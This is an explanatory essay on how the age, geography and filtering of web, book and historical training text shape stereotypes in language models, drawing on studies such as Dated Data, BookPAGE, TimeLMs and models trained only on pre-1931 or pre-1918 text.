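A gap of 2.6 points is small. A random poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points in either direction, so a single poll could miss it. The gap would be 2 points for GPT-6 Astra in September 2027, when its data will be 16 months old, and a little over 4 points for Opus 3 in June 2026.

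At this pace, a model's data would have to be about 13 years old for the model to be 20 points behind the public. None of these companies waits nearly that long to retrain, so if a current model is decades behind on some question, slow retraining is not the main reason. The cause is more likely the older text that remains in a new snapshot, or the way the model uses that text.

While support for same-sex marriage was rising, a model with a gap of 2.6 points would have reflected less support than the public held. Since 2022, as support has fallen, it would have reflected more support than the public held, by a similar amount.

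### Norms that do not change gradually

An average yearly rate is a poor guide when opinion changes suddenly. In Gallup's surveys, moral acceptance of gay and lesbian relations fell from 71% to 64% between 2022 and 2023, then fell two more points over the next three years. A model that reflected opinion in May 2022 would have been off by seven points within a year. Replacing it in 2023 would have removed most of the error, and replacing it again in 2024 would have made little difference.

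Other shifts in attitudes fade while models trained on them are still in use. Dolan (2024) reports in *Black Lives Matter protests in 2020 triggered rapid but fleeting decline* that implicit racial bias in the United States dropped quickly after the protests that summer and then rose again, while explicit bias showed no similar fall. Around 2016, bias about race, skin tone, disability and weight increased for about a year before the decline resumed. A model whose training data ended during one of these episodes could preserve a temporary change in attitudes after it had passed.

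A national average can also hide larger changes within groups. Republican support for same-sex marriage fell by 18 points in four years, or 4.5 points a year. Over the same 21 months, that rate produces a gap of almost 8 points for Republicans, while there is no gap for Democrats. A model writing as a typical voter from each party could therefore be clearly out of date for Republicans but current for Democrats.

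This calculation applies least well to names for groups, because a writer has to choose one. If a community adopts a new name a month after a model's training data ends, a model that relies only on its weights has no information about the change. It may use the old name in every letter it writes until somebody replaces the model. The old name can insult a reader even though average opinion has moved by only 2.6 points.

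## How a web crawl mixes years and countries

The older text in a new snapshot could explain a much longer lag than slow retraining does. A web page has at least two dates: the day somebody wrote it and the day a crawler (a program that collects pages by following links) downloaded it. An essay written in 2011 and downloaded in May 2026 is part of the May 2026 crawl. A cutoff date is the latest possible date for the text and doesn't show how old most of it is.

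### Which pages a crawler reaches

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that Common Crawl misses much of social media because it does not collect pages that require a login. The domains with the most pages in December 2025 included Blogspot, Wikipedia, eBay, the European Union's website and Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias. People who blog or edit wikis therefore contribute a lot of text, while people who post only inside an app may contribute none. Web pages rarely state their author's age, sex or income, so it is hard to say how much these writers differ from the people Gallup interviews.

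Links largely decide which sites the crawler visits. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, explain that Common Crawl, where they work, draws up each month's list from addresses it already knows. It ranks them by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from the rest of the web, which favours well-connected sites. The researchers modelled the crawls of 2020 to 2025 as a permanent core of domains, which appear every time, and a shell of domains that come and go. In this model, the share of one crawl's domains that reappear t crawls later is

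κ + (1 − κ) · c · αᵗ

Here κ is the core's share of all domains, c is the chance that a crawl includes a particular shell domain, and α is the chance that such a domain survives from one crawl to the next. The second term shrinks towards zero as t grows, leaving κ, which Paris and colleagues estimate at about 0.4.

This does not mean that 40% of the text is old, because a permanent domain can publish new pages every day. Page addresses give more detail than domains. According to Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl contains 2.16 billion pages, of which 668 million came from addresses that the crawler had never visited before. The other 69% came from addresses it had already visited.

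When a crawler revisits a page, it seldom gets an identical file. Common Crawl's statistics from 2024 show that the overlap in exact content between monthly crawls is about the same size as the measurement error of 1%. But this comparison counts a page as new if anything in the file has changed, even if the only change is a new advertisement beside an old essay.

### Old versions of the same page

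In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) developed a way to estimate a model's effective cutoff without seeing its training data. They took 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. Then they measured how well several models predicted the opening of each version, using perplexity, which is lower when the prediction is better. A city's article may name one mayor in 2019 and another in 2022, and a model that has mostly seen copies from 2019 will give the earlier name a higher probability. For each model, they averaged the perplexity for each month, after discarding the most extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

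The method worked well on models trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. These models predicted Wikipedia versions from that month best. The later RedPajama models predicted versions from mid-2019 best, even though their training data included a copy from March 2023.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training data for text resembling the 5,000 articles. More than 80% of the matching documents were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, where a 2023 crawl can contain 2016 versions of Wikipedia articles. Software that removes duplicates had missed many of these copies because they differed slightly, for instance in how their citations were numbered. Another collection excluded wikipedia.org but still contained Wikipedia articles that other websites had copied.

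Removing duplicates can make a model's knowledge older. The Pile's developers deliberately included their copy of Wikipedia three times. A model trained on a version of the Pile without these repeats had an earlier effective cutoff, because old copies from the web made up a larger share of its Wikipedia text. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recently crawled page from each group of near-copies. This should help, although a page crawled in 2024 may be a copy of an article from 2017.

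Models' factual knowledge shows a similar lag. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, used Wikipedia tables to write 20,148 questions whose answers had changed repeatedly since 2000. Meta's Llama 2, which has a training cutoff of September 2022, gave answers that best matched the facts of 2019.

These results are out of date, since the models are from 2024 or earlier and developers have since changed how they select data. Researchers are still working on the problem. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for locating the end of a model's training data, notes that a cutoff is hard to interpret even when the developer declares one. It also warns that a model with a search tool may not detect that a question depends on the date, and so may not search for a newer answer.

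These studies measured knowledge of facts, not stereotypes. But the old pages that contain outdated facts also describe people, so the same mechanism could preserve older associations.

### Digitised books

Books can be much older than the web. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists the share of books in the training data of older models: 16% for GPT-3, 13% for Google's PaLM and 4.5% for Meta's first LLaMA. The figures do not show how old the books were.

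A collection of books can also contain later text than its maker intended. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes an attempt to train a model only on Chinese books from before 1840. The first version dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, so it mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Most of the resulting collection dated from 1644 or earlier, but it also included twentieth-century material. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names up to 1840, it continued with the next one.

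Liu then redated the books and trained a new model on 12,262 of them. Liu tested it on histories compiled after 1840, measuring how difficult they were for it to predict compared with a modern model. This relative difficulty was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, while modern models showed almost no difference. The rise was gradual and began before 1840 because the court records that dominated the later part of the collection ended in 1820. Even a carefully built collection can therefore have an effective cutoff that depends on the source. Liu's tests also did not reveal the later text that remained in the books.

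### How data age affects performance

Longpre and colleagues studied the effect of data age more directly. They trained four models of the same design, one each on web data collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each model on material from a known year and tested it on material from many years, in five tasks drawn from news, Twitter and science.

Performance fell by about 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining data and the test, and fine-tuning on material from the right year did not remove this loss. A gap between the fine-tuning data and the test had a larger effect, lowering performance by about 2.8 points per year. The 2022 model did worse than earlier models on material from the Obama years, though models pretrained on old data lost more on new tests than models pretrained on new data lost on old ones.

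This is evidence that the age of the pretraining data can affect a model even after later training. But sorting or summarising articles is a different skill from describing a nurse. These models also had only 1.5 billion weights, and the effect was almost absent in a much smaller version. Since model size matters, the experiment cannot show how strong the effect would be in current commercial models, which are far larger.

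### A worked example of mixed periods

Suppose a snapshot contains text from three periods, and writers used a certain stereotype less often in each successive period.

| Period | Share of the text | Rate of the stereotype | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 20% | 80% | 16 points |
| Middle | 30% | 60% | 18 points |
| Newest | 50% | 40% | 20 points |
| All text | 100% | 54% | 54 points |

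A model that reproduces the overall rate will use the stereotype 54% of the time, although the newest text uses it only 40% of the time. If the software always picks the more likely option, the rate rises to 100%.

Adding new text brings the rate down slowly. The two older periods together have an average rate of 68%. To reach an overall rate of 45%, the newest text would need a share x such that

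0.40x + 0.68(1 − x) = 0.45

This gives x = 0.23/0.28, or about 82%. If the developer keeps all the older text, reaching 82% takes 4.6 times as much new text as before. Repeating the new text or throwing away 78% of the older text would have the same effect on the average. However, Longpre and colleagues found that models generally answered questions best when they trained on all or nearly all of the available sources.

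The example assumes that nothing in the prompt suggests a date. If the prompt instead contains a phrase that is three times as common in the newest text as in the rest, the newest period counts three times as much, and the expected rate is (16 + 18 + 3 × 20) / (20 + 30 + 3 × 50), or 47%. A prompt that clearly signals the newest period could bring the rate close to 40% without any change to the training data.

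Zhao and colleagues showed that models can do something like this with facts. Llama 2 gave more recent answers when the prompt named a year and included a few examples with answers from that year. Fine-tuning on questions with answers from 2022 had a larger effect, improving the score for that year by up to 62%, even though the new questions did not mention a date. The researchers could also shift the model's answers back to 2010. The model had learned both older and newer facts, and its default answers depended partly on which ones it used. If stereotypes work the same way, researchers have to test a model's default directly, for instance with survey questions about particular years.

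### Languages and countries

English made up 40.6% of the pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). Turkish made up 1.3%, Persian 0.7% and Arabic slightly less. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares somewhat earlier shares with each language's number of speakers.

| Language | Share of pages | Share of the world's speakers |
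|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% |

English has by far the most pages, but German and Japanese are more over-represented relative to their number of speakers. Arabic has about a sixth of the pages it would have if pages were proportional to speakers.

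Estimates of English's share of the whole web vary widely with the method. One survey cited in the Persian study puts it at 49.6% of websites. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), which accounts for sites that publish in several languages, puts it at 22% of pages on the million most visited sites. The crawl may therefore contain a larger share of English than the web does. Common Crawl refers to an "overrepresentation of English-language content" and since December 2024 has invited speakers of other languages to suggest sites.

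Language is only a rough guide to a page's country. A filter that keeps only English will keep a newspaper from Lagos and drop a German-language one from Berlin. Web addresses give another clue. In the 2026 crawls, Common Crawl counts 29.7% of pages under European endings such as .de, 8.9% under Asian ones, 3.0% under South American ones and 0.6% under African ones. But 45% are under .com or .net, which don't identify a country.

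These shares have changed over time. In 2015, .com and .net accounted for 76% of pages and Asian domain endings for 0.8%. In a snapshot that combines many years of crawls, the geographic mix therefore varies by year, and the older part has much less text from sites with Asian or African addresses.

The publisher matters as well as the language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched FineWeb-2, a large multilingual collection of web pages, for articles from state media. These articles made up 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 8.3% in Turkmen, but only 0.2% in Chinese, which has far more text from other sources. A model trained on the Uyghur pages would learn a good deal about social groups from outlets that governments run or fund, whether or not most Uyghur speakers share those outlets' views.

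The arithmetic for periods also applies to places. If 90% of the English text about an occupation comes from a country where writers use a stereotype 40% of the time, and 10% comes from a country where they use it 70% of the time, the overall rate is 43%, close to the first country's rate and far from the second's. Naming the second country in the prompt may help, just as naming a year does, if the snapshot contains enough text from there.

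### What filters remove

Quality filters often score a page by how closely it resembles a chosen set of good texts. GPT-3's set included Wikipedia and books, and LLaMA's consisted of pages that Wikipedia cites. Longpre and colleagues tested such a filter and found that it improved models' performance on most tasks but also made them produce more toxic text, meaning text that another program labels as profane, explicit, insulting or threatening. One possible reason is that books scored high on both quality and toxicity.

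Filtering out toxic text had the opposite effect, as the models produced less of it but became worse at recognising it. Toxicity is a poor measure of stereotyping, because a sex scene in a novel can score high while a polite sentence about women belonging at home can score low.

Some filters only look for certain words. The original version of C4, a collection based on a 2019 crawl, left out every page that contained any word on a list of mostly sexual terms. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested this list and three other filters on English sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged, the word list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It flagged 61% of those that mentioned women, 47% of those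 that mentioned men, and 99% of those that mentioned Central Americans.

These percentages cover only sentences that had already set off at least one filter, so they do not give the chance that a filter removes an ordinary page about a transgender person. The choice of filter also makes a large difference to which groups disappear from the data. A classifier from the Allen Institute flagged only 8% of the sentences about Central Americans, and a list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about cisgender people.

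Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. One sentence described fictional characters, including a drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. Two readers cannot represent public opinion, and Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. But the result suggests that these filters discard a lot of text that people would consider harmless. If that text includes much of what members of a group write about themselves, a model will learn about the group mainly from what others write. The researchers did not train a model on the filtered text, so the effect on stereotypes remains untested.

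### Sites that block crawlers

Website owners can also keep text out of a snapshot by listing pages that crawlers should avoid in a file named robots.txt, which Common Crawl says its crawler respects. The crawler also limits how many requests it sends to each server, so some of the most prominent sites have fewer pages in the archive than their importance would suggest. Cheng and colleagues report that Common Crawl removed *New York Times* articles from its recent crawls because of copyright concerns and stopped collecting new ones.

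When websites block crawlers, the text in a snapshot can skew older even if its cutoff date stays the same. Suppose a newspaper began blocking crawlers in 2023. A developer who uses crawls from 2013 onwards may have ten years of the paper's articles and nothing after that. The snapshot would contain the language the paper's journalists used for a social group in 2015, but not the terms they adopted in 2024. Other sites, including some with pages written by AI models, might supply the newer terms, but they may not have the same readers or editorial standards.

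The size of this effect is hard to determine. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable collection of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, shows a drop in volume in 2023. Blocking could have contributed, but so could changes to the list of sites the crawler visits, which had caused a jump in volume in 2017. Developers can also buy access to news archives or run their own crawlers, as Anthropic does, so a commercial model's training data may include articles that Common Crawl lacks.

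## Stereotypes learned from the text of different decades

Old text in fixed training data can preserve an old stereotype only if models learn different things from text of different periods. Researchers test this by training models on one period at a time and comparing them. Some associations, such as who keeps house and who marries whom, change with the date of the text. Others hardly change. For example, models trained on novels from the 1950s link nurses with women about as often as models trained on novels from the 2010s.

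### Word embeddings from old books

Much of the early work used word embeddings. Researchers trained a separate set on the text of each decade and compared the sets. A widely used measure is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which compares two lists of words for groups with two lists of attributes. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, calculate it in two steps. For each attribute word w, they take

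Δ(w) = average similarity of w to the words for group G − average similarity of w to the words for group H

Similarity here means cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. For attribute lists A and B, the score is

WEAT = (mean of Δ over A − mean of Δ over B) / standard deviation of Δ over all words in A and B

The result lies between −2 and 2, and 0 means no measured bias. Suppose G contains words for women, H words for men, A the words "home" and "children", and B the words "salary" and "office". The similarities below are invented.

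| Word | Similarity to women's words | Similarity to men's words | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| home | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| children | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| salary | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| office | 0.21 | 0.25 | −0.04 |

The family words average 0.07 and the career words average −0.01, a difference of 0.08. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.05, so the score is 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6, close to the maximum. Although "salary" is slightly closer to the women's words than to the men's, the score is high because the family words are closer still.

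Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how large the differences are. If all four differences were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and the score would still be 1.6. An association can therefore fade over a century without any change in its WEAT score.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used a related measure on US text from successive decades of the twentieth century. They compared the position of each occupation's name with census figures on who did the job, and found that as women entered an occupation, its name shifted towards the words for women. Spliethöver and colleagues single out the finding that gender bias fell with the women's movement of the 1960s. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames also changed, and included "barbaric" around 1910 and "passive"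 by 1990.

That change hardly turned an insult into a compliment. Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in embeddings from two centuries of English-language books. The traits most closely associated with a group changed a great deal from decade to decade, but their average positive or negative tone stayed fairly steady. Some of the turnover is probably noise, since a tiny shift can drop a trait from the top ten. Still, a model could reproduce outdated traits for a group without describing the group more negatively than recent text does.

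Embeddings from old text can also be unreliable. Spliethöver and colleagues list three problems: small collections give poor embeddings, rare words get worse embeddings than common ones, and words that never occur get none. All three problems are likely to be worse for early decades because less text survives from them. If a collection mentions men far more often than women, the embeddings of words for women will be less accurate, and the score may change for that reason alone.

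To see how much this matters, they collected more than 500,000 articles published between 2010 and 2021 by 47 US news outlets. Based on earlier research in psychology, they expected more bias in conservative outlets than in liberal ones. The standard embeddings did not match that expectation well, and improved methods matched it better but not fully. Bias in news articles may differ from what psychologists observe in people, so the mismatch does not prove that the measure failed. But it appeared even with half a million recent articles, and many historians have less text to work with.

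### Bestselling novels from seven decades

The sentences a language model writes show more directly what it has learned. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) built BookPAGE, a collection of 593 bestselling novels from the 1950s to the 2010s. They fine-tuned seven copies each of Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B, one on the novels of each decade. Each copy completed prompts such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times, and another model, GPT-4, sorted the answers by the gender, race, religion or sexual orientation of the person described.

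The best-known results come from Llama. The chief executive was a woman in 8% of answers from the 1950s copy and 22% from the 2010s copy. When the prompt was about a woman who had just become engaged, her partner was another woman in none of the answers from the 1980s copy and 10% from the 2000s copy. When it was about someone accused of defacing a public monument, 26% of answers from the 1990s copy named Islam, compared with 38% from the 2000s copy. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that these changes reflect feminism, growing gay visibility and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

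They describe the trends as consistent across all three models, but their detailed results are more mixed. The table gives the share of answers in the 1950s copy, then in the 2010s copy.

| Person in the prompt, and answer counted | Llama | Gemini | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive: a woman | 8% → 22% | 20% → 22% | 14% → 30% |
| Person who keeps house: a woman | 50% → 18% | 34% → 16% | 32% → 28% |
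| Nurse: a woman | 74% → 76% | 82% → 74% | 76% → 76% |
| Woman's fiancée: a woman | 2% → 12% | 2% → 10% | 16% → 22% |
| Man's fiancé: a man | 2% → 22% | 6% → 10% | 2% → 34% |
| Person who defaced a monument: a Muslim | 22% → 48% | 22% → 32% | 38% → 42% |
| Brilliant mathematician: Black | 28% → 6% | 20% → 34% | 14% → 10% |

With 50 answers per prompt, Llama's rise from 8% to 22% is a difference of seven answers, which is near the limit of what chance could produce. The trends that appear in all three models are more reliable. Same-sex engagements became more common in every model, for both women and men, and women kept house less often. Men's share of the housekeeping answers stayed the same or fell, while more of the later answers fitted no gender. The mathematician result, which Madhusudan and colleagues call concerning, reversed direction in Gemini.

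The evidence about Islam is also less clear than the headline figure. Llama's copies from the 1960s and 1980s, long before 2001, named Islam in 34% and 36% of their answers about the monument, and in Mixtral the share fell from 44% to 36% between the 1990s and the 2000s. A prompt about credit card fraud fits the explanation better, because the share of answers naming Islam peaked in the 2000s in both Llama (72%) and Mixtral (54%), though it never rose above 4% in Gemini. But when the prompt was about volunteers who hand out food to the needy, the 2010s copies of Llama and Mixtral also named Islam much more often than the 1950s copies did. Part of the increase may be because later novels mention Muslims more.

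### What the modern base model contributes

All 21 copies began as modern models, trained on recent text from the web, and this earlier training shows in their answers. One prompt described an office party where a man introduces "his partner". Llama's 1950s copy made the partner another man in 64% of its answers, and it made a woman's partner another woman in 74%. The likely source is recent English, not popular novels of the 1950s, because in recent English a man who mentions his "partner" is often gay, or at least more often than one who mentions his fiancée.

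The same problem affects the result for "CEO". When Madhusudan and colleagues trained ordinary word embeddings on the 1950s novels, they could not calculate a score for "CEO" because the term did not appear. They count it as an advantage that the fine-tuned copies still produced a result. But if the novels never mention a CEO, the copy's associations with the term must come from its earlier training, perhaps combined with the novels' tendency to show men in charge. The 8% figure therefore reflects a mixture of the 1950s and the recent web.

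For words that did appear, the two methods sometimes gave opposite results. The embeddings placed "murderer" closer to the words for women than to those for men, by almost as wide a margin as "homemaker". In Llama's 1950s copy, the murderer was a man in 88% of answers. An embedding reflects which words occur near each other, and a murderer in a novel often has a female victim, which may be enough to explain the difference. Llama's answers are surely the better guide to the gender of murderers in the novels.

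Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the biases come mainly from the books, because the three models gave similar answers after fine-tuning. Averaged over the decades, for example, all three made the nurse a woman in 69% to 73% of answers. This is weak support, since most of the models that Trinley and colleagues tested also chose "she" for the nurse without being fine-tuned on novels. The comparison between decades is more convincing, because seven copies of each model were fine-tuned in the same way on different novels. A difference between decades that appears in all three models therefore probably comes from the novels.

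The GPT-4 judge is a smaller concern. It misclassified 4 of 50 test answers, or 8%. That hardly matters for the nurse result, but it is as large as some of the figures for the 1950s, where a few mistakes could create or hide a trend. Another concern is that the bestsellers are fiction, mostly by white authors, and fiction has its own conventions. For example, one copy trained on the 1950s novels answered "a Martian" when asked about the race of a person arrested for a mass shooting.

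### Paired sentences and eleven quarters of Twitter

In *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data*, Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados (2024) looked for changes over two and a half years instead of seven decades, which is closer to the gap between releases of commercial models. They tested the March 2020 to September 2022 versions of TimeLMs, a series of small models whose developers updated them every three months on new English-language Twitter posts. These are masked language models, which predict a word from the text on both sides of it instead of continuing a text.

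Zhou and colleagues used paired sentences, one with a stereotype and one that contradicts it. For a sentence S with N tokens s₁ to s_N, they calculated how well it suits the model:

PLL(S) = (1/N) × Σ αᵢ log P(sᵢ | S)

Here P(sᵢ | S) is the probability the model gives to token i in that sentence, and αᵢ is a weight for how much attention the model pays to the token. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence has the higher value:

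bias score = 100 × (pairs where PLL(stereotypical) > PLL(anti-stereotypical)) / (all pairs)

If the stereotypical sentence wins in 29 of 50 pairs, the score is 58. An unbiased model would score about 50. The score counts narrow and wide wins equally, so a small change in the model can flip many close pairs, while a large change may flip none.

The pairs came from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Paid workers in the United States wrote the CrowS-Pairs sentences, which contrast a historically disadvantaged group with an advantaged one in nine areas, including race, age, disability and religion. StereoSet covers race, gender, religion and profession. It offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion for each context, so it can also test whether a model handles ordinary language.

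The overall scores barely changed across the versions. The average was 45.88 on CrowS-Pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.41, and 57.23 on StereoSet, with a standard deviation of 1.09. Scores for individual categories changed more. Religious bias on StereoSet rose from 51 to 63 in two years, and the CrowS-Pairs score for race and skin colour had a standard deviation of 5.77. Some of these changes cancelled out in the overall scores. For example, when the score for race and skin colour rose, the score for sexual orientation tended to fall.

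The rise on StereoSet is weak evidence that Twitter users became more prejudiced about religion, because it may depend on which sentences the benchmark happens to contain. On CrowS-Pairs, the same models leaned against religious stereotypes throughout, with an average score of 42.86. In a category with 80 pairs, a rise of 12 points would mean that the preferred sentence had switched in about ten pairs.

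Zhou and colleagues also examined the posts themselves, which another program labelled as positive or negative. The negative share ranged from 58% to 64% for posts that mentioned common women's names and from 30% to 33% for those that mentioned common men's names. To check their results, they drew five random samples from the posts of early 2020. The samples agreed closely, which suggests that the changes between quarters were more than sampling noise. But in the samples, about 60% of posts mentioning men's names were negative, twice the share in the full set of posts from the same months. A random fifth of the data should not differ so much from the whole, so at least one of those figures is probably wrong, and the large gap between women's and men's names may be wrong too.

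### Inherited weights

There are two explanations for a steady score: the text may not have changed, or the model may not have learned the change. TimeLMs cannot separate them, because each version starts from the weights of the one before. The whole series goes back to RoBERTa, a general model from 2019. Suppose that a model currently uses a stereotype at rate m, that the new text uses it at rate x, and that each update moves the model a fraction f of the way towards the text:

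new m = m + f(x − m)

If m is 60%, x is 40% and f is 0.1, the rate after one update is 58%. A model that learned its new text completely (f = 1) would also reach 58% if the text had only fallen to 58%. A rate of 58% can therefore result from a large change in the text that the model has mostly not learned or a small one that it has fully learned. At f = 0.1, ten updates on text at 40% would bring the model down only to 47%.

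A longer period should make real change easier to see. Zhou and colleagues ran the same tests on COHABERT, a series of models made by further training RoBERTa on American English from the 1810s to 2000.

| Test and category | Twitter, 2020–2022: mean | Standard deviation | Historical text, 1810–2000: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 45.88 | 1.41 | 47.83 | 3.59 |
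| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 48.61 | 2.23 | 45.74 | 2.65 |
| CrowS-Pairs, sexual orientation | 62.55 | 5.36 | 54.64 | 12.74 |
| StereoSet, overall | 57.23 | 1.09 | 49.94 | 1.11 |
| StereoSet, gender | 58.00 | 2.47 | 47.86 | 3.88 |
| StereoSet, religion | 56.04 | 4.81 | 57.15 | 7.65 |

Most categories varied more over the longer period, as expected, but the gender figures are hard to believe as a record of history. On CrowS-Pairs, gender bias varied only slightly more over 190 years than over two and a half years of Twitter. On both tests, the models trained on historical text leaned slightly against gender stereotypes on average, although writers in 1850 were no less inclined than Twitter users to associate women with the home. The Twitter models leaned clearly towards gender stereotypes on StereoSet.

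The overall StereoSet score of 49.94 is about what random guessing would give, which suggests a simpler explanation. A model adapted to the prose of 1850 may have little basis for choosing between two sentences in modern English. These tests also cover stereotypes that Americans recognised around 2020, which may leave out some of the most common ones of 1850. Scores that barely change across decades are therefore weak evidence that the stereotypes in the text stayed the same.

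Training a separate model from scratch for each period would remove the inherited weights. Zhou and colleagues decided against it because each model would take about 15 days to train on eight graphics processors.

### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have since trained models only on historical text. The largest English one is Talkie-1930, with 13 billion weights, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents and court cases from before 1931. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had it complete sentences based on old opinion polls. Its completions described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage", and spanking a child who misbehaves as "justifiable". The researchers sampled many answers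 to each item and gave priority to the position that appeared most often, so these results are unlikely to be flukes.

Talkie-1930 also has a twin with the same design and training budget that was trained on the modern web, so researchers can change the training text while keeping nearly everything else the same. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested both models on *Chronologic*, a set of 866 questions based on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. When the models had to pick out the missing phrase or sentence in a period text, the historical twin was right 39.5% of the time and the web twin 18.2%. The difference must come mainly from the training text. However, the questions cover period language and knowledge in general, and there is no separate result for stereotypes. Yakura and colleagues, who compared Talkie-1930 with the much larger GPT-5.5, recommend using the twins in future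 experiments like theirs.

It is difficult to keep later text out of a historical training set. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, report that Talkie-1930 can name the US president of 1936. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated between 1700 and 1913. It had still learned something about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to library records that date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began, so a volume from the 1960s can be labelled Victorian.

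Facts like these are easy to spot, but Luo and colleagues warn that later social values could also leak in and would be much harder to detect. These values could enter during post-training, because developers often use a modern model to write or grade the example conversations. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues allowed example answers to contain only words from a passage printed before 1914, plus common function words such as "the". They mainly tested TypewriterLM's general ability and knowledge of events, so their work adds little direct evidence about stereotypes.

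### Antisemitic continuations in the Polish models

The most careful study of prejudice in such a model comes from Poland. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models, the largest with 349 million weights, on 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. The models contain very little information about anything later. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the largest model gave the year 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

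Kocur then gave the two larger models a phrase from the newspapers of the time, "The Jewish question in Galicia". Both continued it as a newspaper column. The model with 107 million weights wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for local office, a stock figure of the period's antisemitic writing. The largest model imitated a population study and made up the numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews but a total of 82,000 in the whole province.

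The phrase itself makes this kind of text more likely, so Kocur also measured how often it appears when the prompt mentions no group. Of 2,577 continuations by the largest model, 12.4% referred to a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these 320 passages, in random order, and judged three prejudiced. This suggests that about 9% of the passages that mention a group, or roughly 1% of all continuations, are prejudiced, though with only three cases the true rate could easily be a third of that or more than twice as high. The model usually writes about other subjects, but when a reader asks it about Jews, it is likely to repeat the prejudices of the old press.

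Kocur also had five modern language models judge 301 passages for prejudice using the same written criterion. The highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest, so the result of a study that used a single model to judge old text could depend heavily on which model it used. GPT-4's task in the BookPAGE study was much easier, since it mostly had to find a pronoun or the name of a religion.

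### What was printed and what people believed

Yakura and colleagues warn against treating these models as direct evidence of what people thought in a given period, because only some people could write, publish and have their work preserved. Later choices narrow the record further. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from the collections of Harvard's library, and about four fifths of the Polish text comes from the Jagiellonian library in Kraków. Almost all the Polish documents come from the Internet Archive, and 94% of those are issues of periodicals. The image of the tavern-keeper therefore comes from the press of the time, and many Poles who wrote nothing may have thought better or worse of their Jewish neighbours.

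Printed sources also disagreed with one another. One question in *Chronologic* concerns the role of Thomas Macaulay, a British official, in bringing Western education to India. In 1882, a British government commission credited Macaulay's advocacy. Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and historian, wrote in 1922 that Indians had led the way and had founded the Hindu College well before Macaulay's memorandum. A model trained on both books could give either answer, and how often it gave each would depend on how many similar books a library had kept.

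There is no good way to check a model trained only on historical text against what people believed at the time. Regular opinion polls in the United States began only in the mid-1930s, after the cutoff of every such model described here. The lack of polls matters less for studying what a model learns, because the model learns only from text. It becomes a problem when someone uses the difference between an old model and a new one to measure how much a society has changed.

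### Single periods and mixed snapshots

For some stereotypes, there is now evidence that the date of the text affects what a model learns, beyond a correlation between the two. When Madhusudan and colleagues changed the novels but kept the model and the procedure the same, the answers about engagements and housework changed in all three models. The models trained from scratch also show that old text alone is enough to teach a stereotype, since the Polish models could have learned about the tavern-keeper from almost nothing else.

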